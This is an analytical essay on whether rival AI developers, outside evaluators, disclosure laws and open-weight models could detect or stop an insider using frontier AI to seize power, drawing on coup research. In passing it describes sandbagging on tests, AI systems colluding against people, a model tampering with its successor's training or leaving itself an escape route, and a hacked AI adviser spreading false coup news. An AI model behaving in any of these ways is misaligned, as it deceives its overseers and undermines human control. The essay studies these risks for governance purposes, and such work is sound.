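In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that the leading company's leaders would keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) secret for months while they used it to automate their research. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. The leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder and being shut down. Only they, the security staff and a few teams would know what the newest systems could do. He guessed that new capabilities already existed for three to nine months before the public heard of them.

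Automation makes the secret easier to keep because fewer people have to know it. Kokotajlo compares AGI with Dragonfly and Maven, two Google projects that needed more staff. Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China, and Maven analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. News of both got out in 2018.

To see how much the number of people matters, suppose that everyone who knows the secret has a 1% chance of telling an outsider in any given month. If *n* people know it for *m* months, the chance that at least one of them talks is

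1 − 0.99^(*nm*).

| People who know | Chance of a leak in one month | Chance of a leak in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 26% | 84% |
| 5 | 5% | 26% |

The 1% figure is invented, and people don't decide independently whether to talk. Plotters would choose loyal colleagues, but a single alarming order might persuade several people to talk at once. Still, the table shows why a short plot among a handful of people is much harder to detect than a secret research programme. Thirty people would probably give away a new model's existence within half a year, but if only five of them knew what it was for, the plot would probably stay hidden.

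Even a leak might not help. Kokotajlo expects that anyone using AGI to take power would first bring in the president, with a story about keeping the technology from China. A whistleblower would then look like a traitor, and a rival that took its suspicions to the White House could be warning someone already involved.

Kokotajlo was not certain that such secrecy would be possible. For example, AGI would be difficult to conceal if it had to learn from millions of conversations with customers. The leading companies have also been more open in 2026 than he predicted. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Competitors know roughly what is happening at Anthropic because Amodei wanted a slowdown and so had a reason to tell them.

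An insider could also make a model look weaker than it is. A company can instruct or train a model to give wrong answers on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, or it can give testers an older version. It would have little reason to do this with a product, because customers buy models that score well, and no need to do it with a model that outsiders aren't allowed to test. Sandbagging becomes a problem once a law or an agreement requires the company to submit its internal models for testing. Testers would then need to check that they had the right model, and to see training records and everyday use as well as scores.

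### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest look outsiders have published at how much a frontier developer's AI is speeding up the developer's research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about fifteen interviews with staff, examined data on computing power, headcount and AI use, and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it.

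Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a problem for anyone relying on those rivals to raise the alarm. The facts that would best show them how far ahead the leader is would also help them catch up, so even an honest company has a strong reason to withhold them.

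METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what the withheld evidence concerns, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the full text. On 4 December, White (2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*) refused on the company's behalf but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that can read it in private.

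Anthropic's risk report shows how much a public document can leave out without stating anything false. In the public version, published in August, the company reported a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

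The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A competitor who read only the public version could not have known how close the models were to it.

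### What the law makes companies disclose

Amodei was still proposing federal legislation in November 2026, and the binding American rules on frontier models come from the states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's Senate Bill 53 covers internal models as well as products. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that developers must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, secure unreleased models and govern their internal use. They must also maintain channels for whistleblowers and not retaliate against them. Developers must publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks when they release it, but not if it never leaves the company.

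The largest developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses (Mayer Brown, 2025). Developers submit them confidentially under the statute (reproduced by CounselStack), so competitors can't read them. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee) and say whether internal use was involved.

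These rules make it riskier to lie. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But an insider could still conceal a lot. The committee's analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a quiet takeover of a government might do neither. The law sets no particular standard for the disclosures, and ZwillGen notes that companies may redact the public ones to protect trade secrets or security. Three months is also a long time in AI development. OpenAI released a model that always failed the British government's hardest hacking test, and just eight weeks later it released one that always passed.

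### Evaluators with desks inside the company

An outside evaluator can look at a company's secrets without passing them to its competitors, which avoids the problem with METR's redactions. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

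Later that month, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and that METR's team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. In November, Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a future law.

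Evaluators' terms have improved quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it didn't remove anything. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR internal access. They joined Anthropic in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use themselves.

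That study was about AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, but an evaluator looking for a power grab would have to watch the developers themselves. The evidence would be in records of what senior people ask the models to do, which projects get computing power without the usual approval, and who can switch off the logs. Amodei's description of the evaluators' job covers safety practices and the alignment of models but does not mention how executives use them. Evaluators with access to the company's tools might find such evidence by accident, but a careful plotter would keep it where they had no reason to look.

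As long as evaluators' access is voluntary, the executives they would need to watch can end it. Doing so would at least be conspicuous. If METR published on a fixed schedule and suddenly stopped, competitors would have a clearer warning than any test score could provide. A law requiring access would be better still, because an insider would have to break it to shut the evaluators out.

### Making companies release what they use

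Another approach is to stop companies from having secret models. Under the sales rule that Cotra proposed on Planned Obsolescence, competitors could buy the leader's best model, test it and know almost immediately if the leader had pulled far ahead. Competitors couldn't enforce the rule themselves, because they can't ask to buy a model they don't know exists, so the rule depends on third-party checks.

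Patel proposes a narrower rule. Amodei had suggested that a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. This would allow at most about four generations a year and give competitors three months to study each one before it contributed to the next.

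Patel's rule, however, restricts only AI research. An insider could obey it and still use an unreleased model to break into computers or plan a coup. Cotra's rule would require the model to be on sale first, so it protects better against a surprise attack.

Neither rule would show competitors everything an insider could do. Patel accepts that companies should add safeguards before release, and that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research. An insider could use the same model without those restrictions and with far more computing power. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that the companies have something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. A competitor with a large budget would narrow that gap, but most customers could not.

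The main objection to both rules is that they would spread dangerous capabilities. Some people think the best internal models are already too powerful to release, because a persistent user might trick one into helping with a biological weapon and the monitoring might not catch it. Patel replies that a company whose safeguards are that unreliable should be even more afraid to let the model build its successor, because an untrustworthy model could tamper with the next model's training data or leave it a way to escape.

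This answer is good if the danger comes from the model but weaker if it comes from the user, because an obedient model that is safe with a few researchers can be deadly once terrorists have it. Patel says that the problems of public release are a subset of those a company must solve before it lets AI build AI, but stopping millions of strangers from misusing a model is a different job from supervising a few hundred staff. However, this objection holds only if the staff are trustworthy, and the worry about insiders is that some may not be.

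Kokotajlo's proposals avoid some of this trade-off. Once its AI passed certain scores, a company would publish its best internal results on every important test. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it was still using, and let employees criticise its safety case in public without prior approval. Terrorists would not get the weights, and the company would find it very hard to hide a stronger model. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo once opposed this much openness because he thought it would make competitors race harder. He now believes they will race about as hard as they can whatever they are told. Anthropic evidently disagrees, since it removed a lot from METR's report to avoid helping competitors.

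## Could rivals stop an attempt they had noticed?

A rival company that has discovered a plot has no soldiers and no power to arrest anyone, search a building or seize a computer. It can tell others what it knows, supply software and refuse to do business. Nearly everything it might achieve depends on someone else, usually the government, using that help to act. This is a serious weakness if the plotters include the officials who would have to act.

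### What a company can do

Nobody has rehearsed most of the measures below, so the times are rough judgements.

| Measure | Time needed | Would a weaker model do? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the public and the state | Hours to publish, longer to convince anyone | Yes, a warning needs no model |
| Lend models to defenders | Days if they already have access, otherwise weeks or months | Only if it is close to the attacker's |
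| Find and fix flaws an attacker would use | Days to find, often months to fix | Partly |
| Examine suspect models | Weeks, and only with inside access | Often not |
| Press suppliers to cut off computing power | Minutes once the supplier agrees | Yes, this needs no model |

The easiest measure is to warn people. Officials may discount a competitor's accusation, so a rival would do better to give them something they can check, such as a working demonstration that an outsider can get into a ministry's network.

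Anthropic has already tried lending a model to defenders. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before others had models as good. But Anthropic was a leading developer sharing its best model when there was no emergency. In an emergency, a rival's model might be worse than the attacker's, and the government would first have to decide whether to allow it on classified networks. Officials who had just learned that one company's AI might be disloyal would have reason to doubt another company's too.

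A competitor can't get enough access to examine the suspect models on its own. Forethought recommends that auditors see a model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code, the history of changes to that code and other logs. The suspect company holds all of these, so a court or ministry would have to obtain them, and could then ask the competitor's engineers to help examine them. Even then, weaker AI may miss a loyalty that stronger AI has concealed. If the government had another model ready, it would be quicker to switch to that one without proving anything.

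Cutting off computing power could be the fastest measure against a company that rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Google is much less exposed because it owns so many of its chips. A supplier would probably want a court order or a government request before breaking a contract and shutting down a service that hospitals and ministries might be using. It might also distrust a warning from a rival developer, since every developer would like to see a competitor shut down. A plotter who expected the cutoff could move the model first. Copying a five-terabyte file over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes a little over an hour, though the plotter would still need enough chips at the other end. If the plotter ran the company that owned the data centres, they could cut off defenders who relied on them.

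### Flaws are quicker to find than to fix

Project Glasswing also provides some evidence of how quickly AI can make software safer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Verifying, reporting and repairing flaws had replaced finding them as the slow part of the work. By the same date, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects. The maintainers had confirmed repairs to 97 of the flaws, or 6%.

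Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings in open-source software. In early September, it listed 26,153 findings and 202 fixes (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Two months later, it listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Between those dates, the ledger gained about 200 findings a day and one fix every four days. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, argues that the Glasswing programme is overwhelming maintainers with reports of little value. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for moving data over the internet, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

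The ledger makes repairs look slower than they are. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Anthropic had also gone months without updating it before September, so it may be missing some fixes. The 6% figure from May is a fairer measure than 217 out of 37,966, because maintainers can't repair a flaw that nobody has told them about. Even so, 6% after about six weeks would be a poor result if an attack were coming.

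In an emergency, people would work faster and on fewer flaws. A rival that knew which systems the plotters meant to attack might get the worst ones fixed in days. But publishing a fix may expose everyone who has not yet installed it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack.

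A slightly weaker model might be good enough at finding software vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds them better than other models do. If he is right, a rival's model would find many of the same flaws, and people would still be the bottleneck. But finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and the AI Security Institute's results on its hardest test network suggest that small differences between models matter more when a model has to carry out a whole operation.

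### A week against four months

The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who maintain a worldwide record of coups since 1950, count one as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. A company that trails the leader by months can't make up much ground in a week. If it keeps improving at its usual rate, the share of the gap it closes is

time available / lag.

The table applies this to a seizure that takes seven days, with different amounts of warning. The gap is the one at the time of the warning, and the leader may have moved further ahead since then.

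| Warning before the seizure | Rival six weeks behind | Rival four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 6% |
| One month | 88% | 31% |
| Three months | All of it | 81% |

Faster research does not change these shares if the lag stays the same, because the gap grows in proportion to the rival's progress.

The table also overstates the rival's position, because AI improves one model at a time. A training run may take three months, and a company cannot put a partly trained model to work. During a seizure lasting days, it has only the models it has already trained, including any it has not released. It can run them on more chips, let them think for longer or remove their safeguards, but it can do little else. Repairs that defenders have already installed also matter, which is why Forethought recommends using strong hacking AI to harden governments, AI companies and essential infrastructure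 before such AI is in wide use.

Research on coups offers a little evidence that preparing early helps. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) examines what happened to leaders during coups from 1950 to 2017. Plotters who captured the leader were more likely to succeed, and capture was less likely if the regime had already created a presidential guard.

The seven-day mark is only a researcher's cut-off, and people sometimes reverse a coup after it. A rival that catches up in the fourth month could in principle help them. But by then the new ruler might have shut the rival down or taken its chips. Forethought also fears that AI could keep such a ruler in power indefinitely. Slower plans for seizing power, such as those that need new factories, would give rivals more time.

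### Can slightly weaker AI hold off stronger AI?

Defenders have some advantages, such as greater combined computing power, that could make up for a worse model. By Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, OpenAI's four large American rivals together had about two and a half times as much computing power as OpenAI, and Anthropic's four had about four times as much as Anthropic. The rivals would have to take most of it away from customers and research, and agree on what to do with it. But an insider would also struggle to divert a whole company's chips without anyone objecting.

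Extra computing power helps most with work that can be split into many pieces. A thousand copies of a model can each check a different part of a program, but they may still miss a flaw that is too subtle for any one of them to understand.

Defenders also have legitimate access to their own systems, so they can read the source code and logs, change passwords, restore old copies of a system or disconnect it. If they have had notice, they can do much of this before the attack starts. The attacker has to discover how the system works and avoid being seen.

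Layers of protection help too. Take an attack that has to get through four stages, where the attacker knows five usable flaws at each stage. The defence holds if all five flaws are closed at any one stage. If defenders close each flaw with probability *f*, independently of the others, their chance of stopping the attack is

1 − (1 − *f*⁵)⁴.

With *f* at 90%, the chance is about 97%, so a model that misses one flaw in ten would be good enough. At 60% the chance falls to 28%, and at the 6% repair rate from Glasswing's early weeks it is almost zero. But real flaws are not independent. The ones a weaker model misses are probably the subtle ones that a stronger attacker would use, and they may all be at the same stage.

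These advantages may not be enough if the leader's AI is so far ahead that only the same AI could protect people from it, which is the case Cotra worries about on Planned Obsolescence. More copies of a weaker model and better access to the logs don't help much if the defenders' models can't recognise the attacker's methods. Cotra also expects that people may need AI to filter out propaganda, and defenders can't make people resistant to propaganda by patching software.

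Forethought describes another way for a gap to become decisive. If one company's AI is much better than the rest at military research, it may end up designing most military systems and reusing the same software and techniques in many of them. A few flaws could then expose most of the armed forces' machines at once, and layered defenses would not help because each layer would have the same flaws.

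The defenders may also be unable to trust their own AI. Cotra notes that rival AI systems will probably have similar training, and that if this training goes wrong in both, the systems might cooperate against the people on both sides. This danger comes from AI with its own aims rather than from a human plotter, but it is a reason not to assume that a second company's model is safe merely because it belongs to a competitor.

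The case for defence looks good when the gap is a few points on a capability index and defenders have had time to prepare. The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models is currently about that small. The case is much weaker if either condition fails. Faster AI research could undermine both, because it would widen the gap without shortening the few weeks human maintainers need to install repairs.

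### What happened when rulers kept rival armies

No company has yet tried to stop another from seizing a state. The closest evidence comes from rulers who divide their armed forces so that each part can oppose a coup by another, a practice known as counterbalancing. They set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's chain of command. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), the political scientist Erica De Bruin tested whether counterbalancing works, and she expanded the study into a 2020 book. The book tracks security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, using more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*).

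De Bruin found that coups against rulers with rival forces were less likely to succeed. There are two plausible reasons. Commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so they have trouble planning a coup together without arousing suspicion. And some forces, such as a presidential guard, have reason to fight a coup because a new regime may demote or disband them. De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, to see which reason mattered more. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, the threat of resistance was much more prominent than the difficulty of coordinating.

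However, they did not reduce the number of attempts. Creating a new force was followed by higher odds of a coup attempt in the next year, which De Bruin attributes to resentment in the regular army. New militias and intelligence services were associated with more attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no statistically significant effect. The case studies only partly fit this pattern. Sierra Leone and Cuba, which created paramilitary police, did well and Mali's militia failed, but in Ghana the new force that failed to protect the ruler was a presidential guard.

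The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin could not rule out another explanation for the extra attempts, which is that rulers who already fear a coup are more likely both to create a new force and to face a coup whatever they do. This problem affects the finding about attempts more than the finding about success.

Other researchers have reached different results. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*, summarises a study by Powell in which the number of effective ground combat organisations had no significant effect on coup attempts or their outcomes, while paramilitary forces reduced both attempts and their success. Böhmelt and Pilster found that the risk of a coup fell as states approached two equally strong military organisations, then rose again beyond that point. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, supports De Bruin on deterrence. It found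 that precautions against coups gave rulers more time in power but did not necessarily make officers less inclined to try. The economist Jerg Gutmann's own research also left him unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

De Bruin found that rival forces made coups fail more often, but did not find that they made coups rarer. If plotters weighed their odds carefully, they should have attempted fewer coups. Perhaps they overrate their chances, or perhaps creating rival forces gives them a new grievance. This weakens the case for expecting rival companies to work mainly as a deterrent.

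Stopping a coup can also cause harm. De Bruin found that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. In the Dominican Republic, a 1963 coup was bloodless, but one in 1965 led to war. If two companies' AI systems fought over a government's networks, people who depended on them might suffer even if the right side won.

### Looking like the winner

Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing power* that a coup, once begun, is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Singh contrasts this with a battle, which the stronger side wins, and an election, which the more popular side wins. The book draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with participants.

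An officer who has to choose a side mostly wants to avoid being on the losing one. Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed, *J* the cost of joining a coup that fails and *R* the cost of resisting one that succeeds. Resisting is the safer choice when

*p* < *J* / (*J* + *R*).

If resisting a successful coup would be as bad for the officer as joining a failed one, the officer resists whenever the coup looks more likely to fail than to succeed. If it would be three times as bad, the officer resists only when *p* is below 25%. News that lowers the estimate of *p* from 30% to 20% would then lead the officer to resist, even if the government gained no soldiers.

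Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain, which Singh calls "making a fact". This explains why they target radio and television stations so early and why coups involve so little bloodshed. Officers told Singh that they did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or fire on their own colleagues.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) retells Singh's account of Moscow in August 1991. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters lost confidence and called off their attack on the parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major television station and announced that they had won. The announcement had little effect because President Erdoğan reached the nation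 through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

For a rival company, these cases are more encouraging than De Bruin's. A credible public warning in the first hours might matter more than a better model, which would take time to train. Google and Meta also own channels through which huge numbers of people get their news, so a plotter at another company would find it hard to silence everyone, though an insider at either of those two would start out with such a channel.

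AI could also make it easier to create a false impression of victory. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army uses the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support. An officer who also had an AI adviser from another company could compare the answers.

Singh's theory has weak points. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, observes that the theory's statistical support rests only on the plotters' rank and the outcomes of earlier coups. Coups by senior officers do succeed more often, but that may be because generals command more troops, not because people find them more convincing. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* questions Singh's use of a 1967 attempt in Ghana, where the plotters spread plenty of confusion but loyal mid-level officers arrested them anyway. Seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth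 were in Ghana.

Orbach adds a case from Tokyo in February 1936. Junior officers killed several leaders and occupied part of the city, and for a few hours some of the undecided seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and the plotters lost their support within days. A company has no such authority. It can tell people that a coup is illegal, but it needs a court, a parliament or a commander to issue a ruling or order that soldiers will obey.

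### How far companies resemble armies

The comparison is closest where De Bruin found the strongest effect. Like a presidential guard, a rival company has its own leaders and might lose its future if a plot succeeded. It could start resisting without orders from the threatened government, though it might not want to.

A rival AI developer lacks the physical access that helps counterbalancing forces stop a coup. In an interview published as Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin says that these forces report to the regime independently of the army and have access to the centres of power that plotters try to capture. A palace guard can block a coup the minute it starts, but a software company across the country first has to persuade someone to give it access, install its product and act on the results.

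De Bruin's evidence also comes from countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States, and it concerns traditional military coups rather than leaders who overstay their term. Powell and Thyne, too, count only illegal and overt attempts, so such data would not include a chief executive who gradually made a government dependent on secretly loyal AI. If the head of state were part of the plot, the forces that report to that person might help it.

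The danger of creating a new rival applies only loosely to AI companies, because a chief executive has no regular army to resent a new competitor. But if a government suddenly gave a rival company chips or military contracts to balance a dominant one, the dominant company's insiders might act before the rival was ready. A government that wants several capable suppliers would be safer building them up early, before anyone has enough power to retaliate.

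The biggest difference may be that a plotter's forces could be machines. Every mechanism in this research depends on people who can change their minds. De Bruin's guards resist because they fear for their jobs, and Singh's officers desert when they think the plotters are losing. Drones that obey one person would not desert because the coup was failing. Rivals would have to disable them, which would require access to the drones and good enough AI.

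## What do open-weight models add?

A rival company can help stop a power grab only if its executives decide to. They could instead stay out of it, withdraw their model from sale or lend it to the plotters. They can't control who uses an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded its parameters can run it without permission.

When the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost access to it. An order to a developer could not have taken away a model that customers had already downloaded and were running on their own machines. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the episode gave the industry good reason to fear limits on open models too.

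### Ownership and defence

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues for open models on the grounds that their users can own them. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. "They own it, and that is the whole idea," Krikorian writes. But these models are small, and owning one would not protect a government ministry from an AI with superhuman hacking skills.

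In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI quickly overpowers humanity. He objects that the scenario gives one side extraordinary new powers while everybody else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors. Someone facing a superhumanly persuasive AI could run a slightly weaker one on their own computer to point out its tricks. He thinks defence is hopeless only if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, so he sees spreading the technology as a way to maintain a balance of power.

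Buterin calls these arguments speculative, and they concern an AI with aims of its own rather than a chief executive. They also assume that the leading AI does not control the local police and other security forces, cannot hack every defence at once, and does not dominate what people read and hear. A company that sells AI to the police and the army already has its systems inside them, so an insider there is well placed to break the first assumption. Buterin warns of this danger too, saying that governments "could get lazy and all depend on Palantir", the American defence software company.

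Anyone can also study an open-weight model's internals, retrain it and question it for months without the developer seeing what they ask. But outside researchers rarely get everything they would need to find a secret loyalty. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none included the full recipe for the training data, which Forethought wants auditors to see. And if someone did hide a loyalty in a popular open model, nobody could recall the copies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, points out that people can adapt and rename such a model and build it into other products until its origin is very hard to trace.

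### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Downloading a model is free, but running a large one is not. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the developer's description of its model, gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 uses only 104 billion of them, under 4%, for each token it processes. However, it uses a different selection each time, so the machine has to keep all of them in fast memory. The memory needed, in bytes, is

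parameters × bits per parameter / 8,

which gives 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits and 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits. Moonshot released K3 at 4 bits. The second row of the table shows what a model of the same size would need at the higher precision.

| Precision | Memory for the parameters | Servers with eight AMD MI355X chips | Servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.4 terabytes | 1 | 3 |
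| 8 bits | 2.8 terabytes | 2 | 5 |

AMD fits K3 onto a single server with eight of its chips, leaving about a terabyte of memory to spare. The cloud company Thunder Compute says that no single server can hold the model, but that is true of a server with eight H100s, which have much less memory at 80 gigabytes each. A university, a ministry or a medium-sized company could therefore own a working copy, though a household would need a weaker model. In Mozilla's September comparison, the best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the top score on Artificial Analysis's index.

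One working copy is a long way from an AI workforce. Thunder Compute reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving K3 to many users. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate, which would be enough for

1,740,000 / 64 ≈ 27,000

installations of that size. Even 50,000 chips, few enough for an insider to divert without outsiders noticing, would be enough for some 780 installations, each handling many tasks at once. If a hundred universities had one installation each, the insider would still have nearly eight times as many. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its own models, so the comparison is rough.

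Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, explains that having more chips can improve a model's answers as well as increase their number, because developers increasingly get better results by letting a model think longer on each question. Ord cites research suggesting that using ten times as much computing power at this stage can help as much as using three to ten times as much in training. Two people with the same weights can therefore get very different performance, and Ord concludes that open weights would matter somewhat less, for good and ill, if this trend continued. The exception is anyone who needs only a few answers, such as a defender who wants to know whether one program contains a back door and can let K3 work on it for days.

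Defenders can use open-weight models without owning chips, because many companies rent out access to the models. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that one such company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. That is a lot of capacity outside the frontier developers, but it depends on data centres, and whoever controls the chips there can turn them off, even though nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released.

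Organisations also need practice with open models before a crisis, because a ministry that first tried to install K3 during a coup would probably finish too late. In a developer survey that Mozilla published with the research company SlashData, open models reached production use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla attributes the gap to poor tools rather than poor models.

### A few suppliers, most of them Chinese

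OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Mozilla, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most, so its figures don't represent the whole market. But the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) also describes Chinese developers as the global default for open weights.

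This supply depends on a handful of companies and one government continuing to give away expensive models. The House committees found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses and had support from state investment funds and subsidised computing power. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The committees want America to build an alternative, so they have a reason to stress these risks. Still, American companies have changed course too. Meta gave away its Llama models but has kept the weights of Muse Wonder private.

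The US government might also have cut off the supply of Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, says that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering ways to discourage their use, including limits on government purchases and security warnings. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to use their technology. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a ban in his first post on X. Huang shared an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

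Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated banning Chinese open-weight models and decided against it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, by mid-October, the government had not put developers on the Entity List over distillation and was relying instead on purchasing bans and support for American models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted on Slashdot, called a complete ban "ultimately impossible". A ban would certainly do little about copies that people already have. But purchasing bans affect government agencies, which are among the defenders who would most need an independent model in a coup.

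There are also signs that the American supply of open-weight models is growing. Mozilla noted that a major American developer had returned to open weights over the summer, and Amazon released Ergo at the start of December. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute proposes a legal safe harbour for developers that release weights. These developments could make the supply less dependent on Beijing, but Ergo was about six months behind the leader when it came out, and Amazon may not release another open-weight model.

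If the releases stopped, the models people had already downloaded would keep working but would soon be out of date. Open-weight models trailed by about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in May. If the best score kept rising by 14 points a year, a year without new releases would leave them

8 + 14 = 22 points

behind. Their users could do little about this. As the blogger Scott Alexander observes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, people who have the weights can use a model but can't improve on it as a frontier developer would, because that takes enormous computing power.

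### Criminals can download them too

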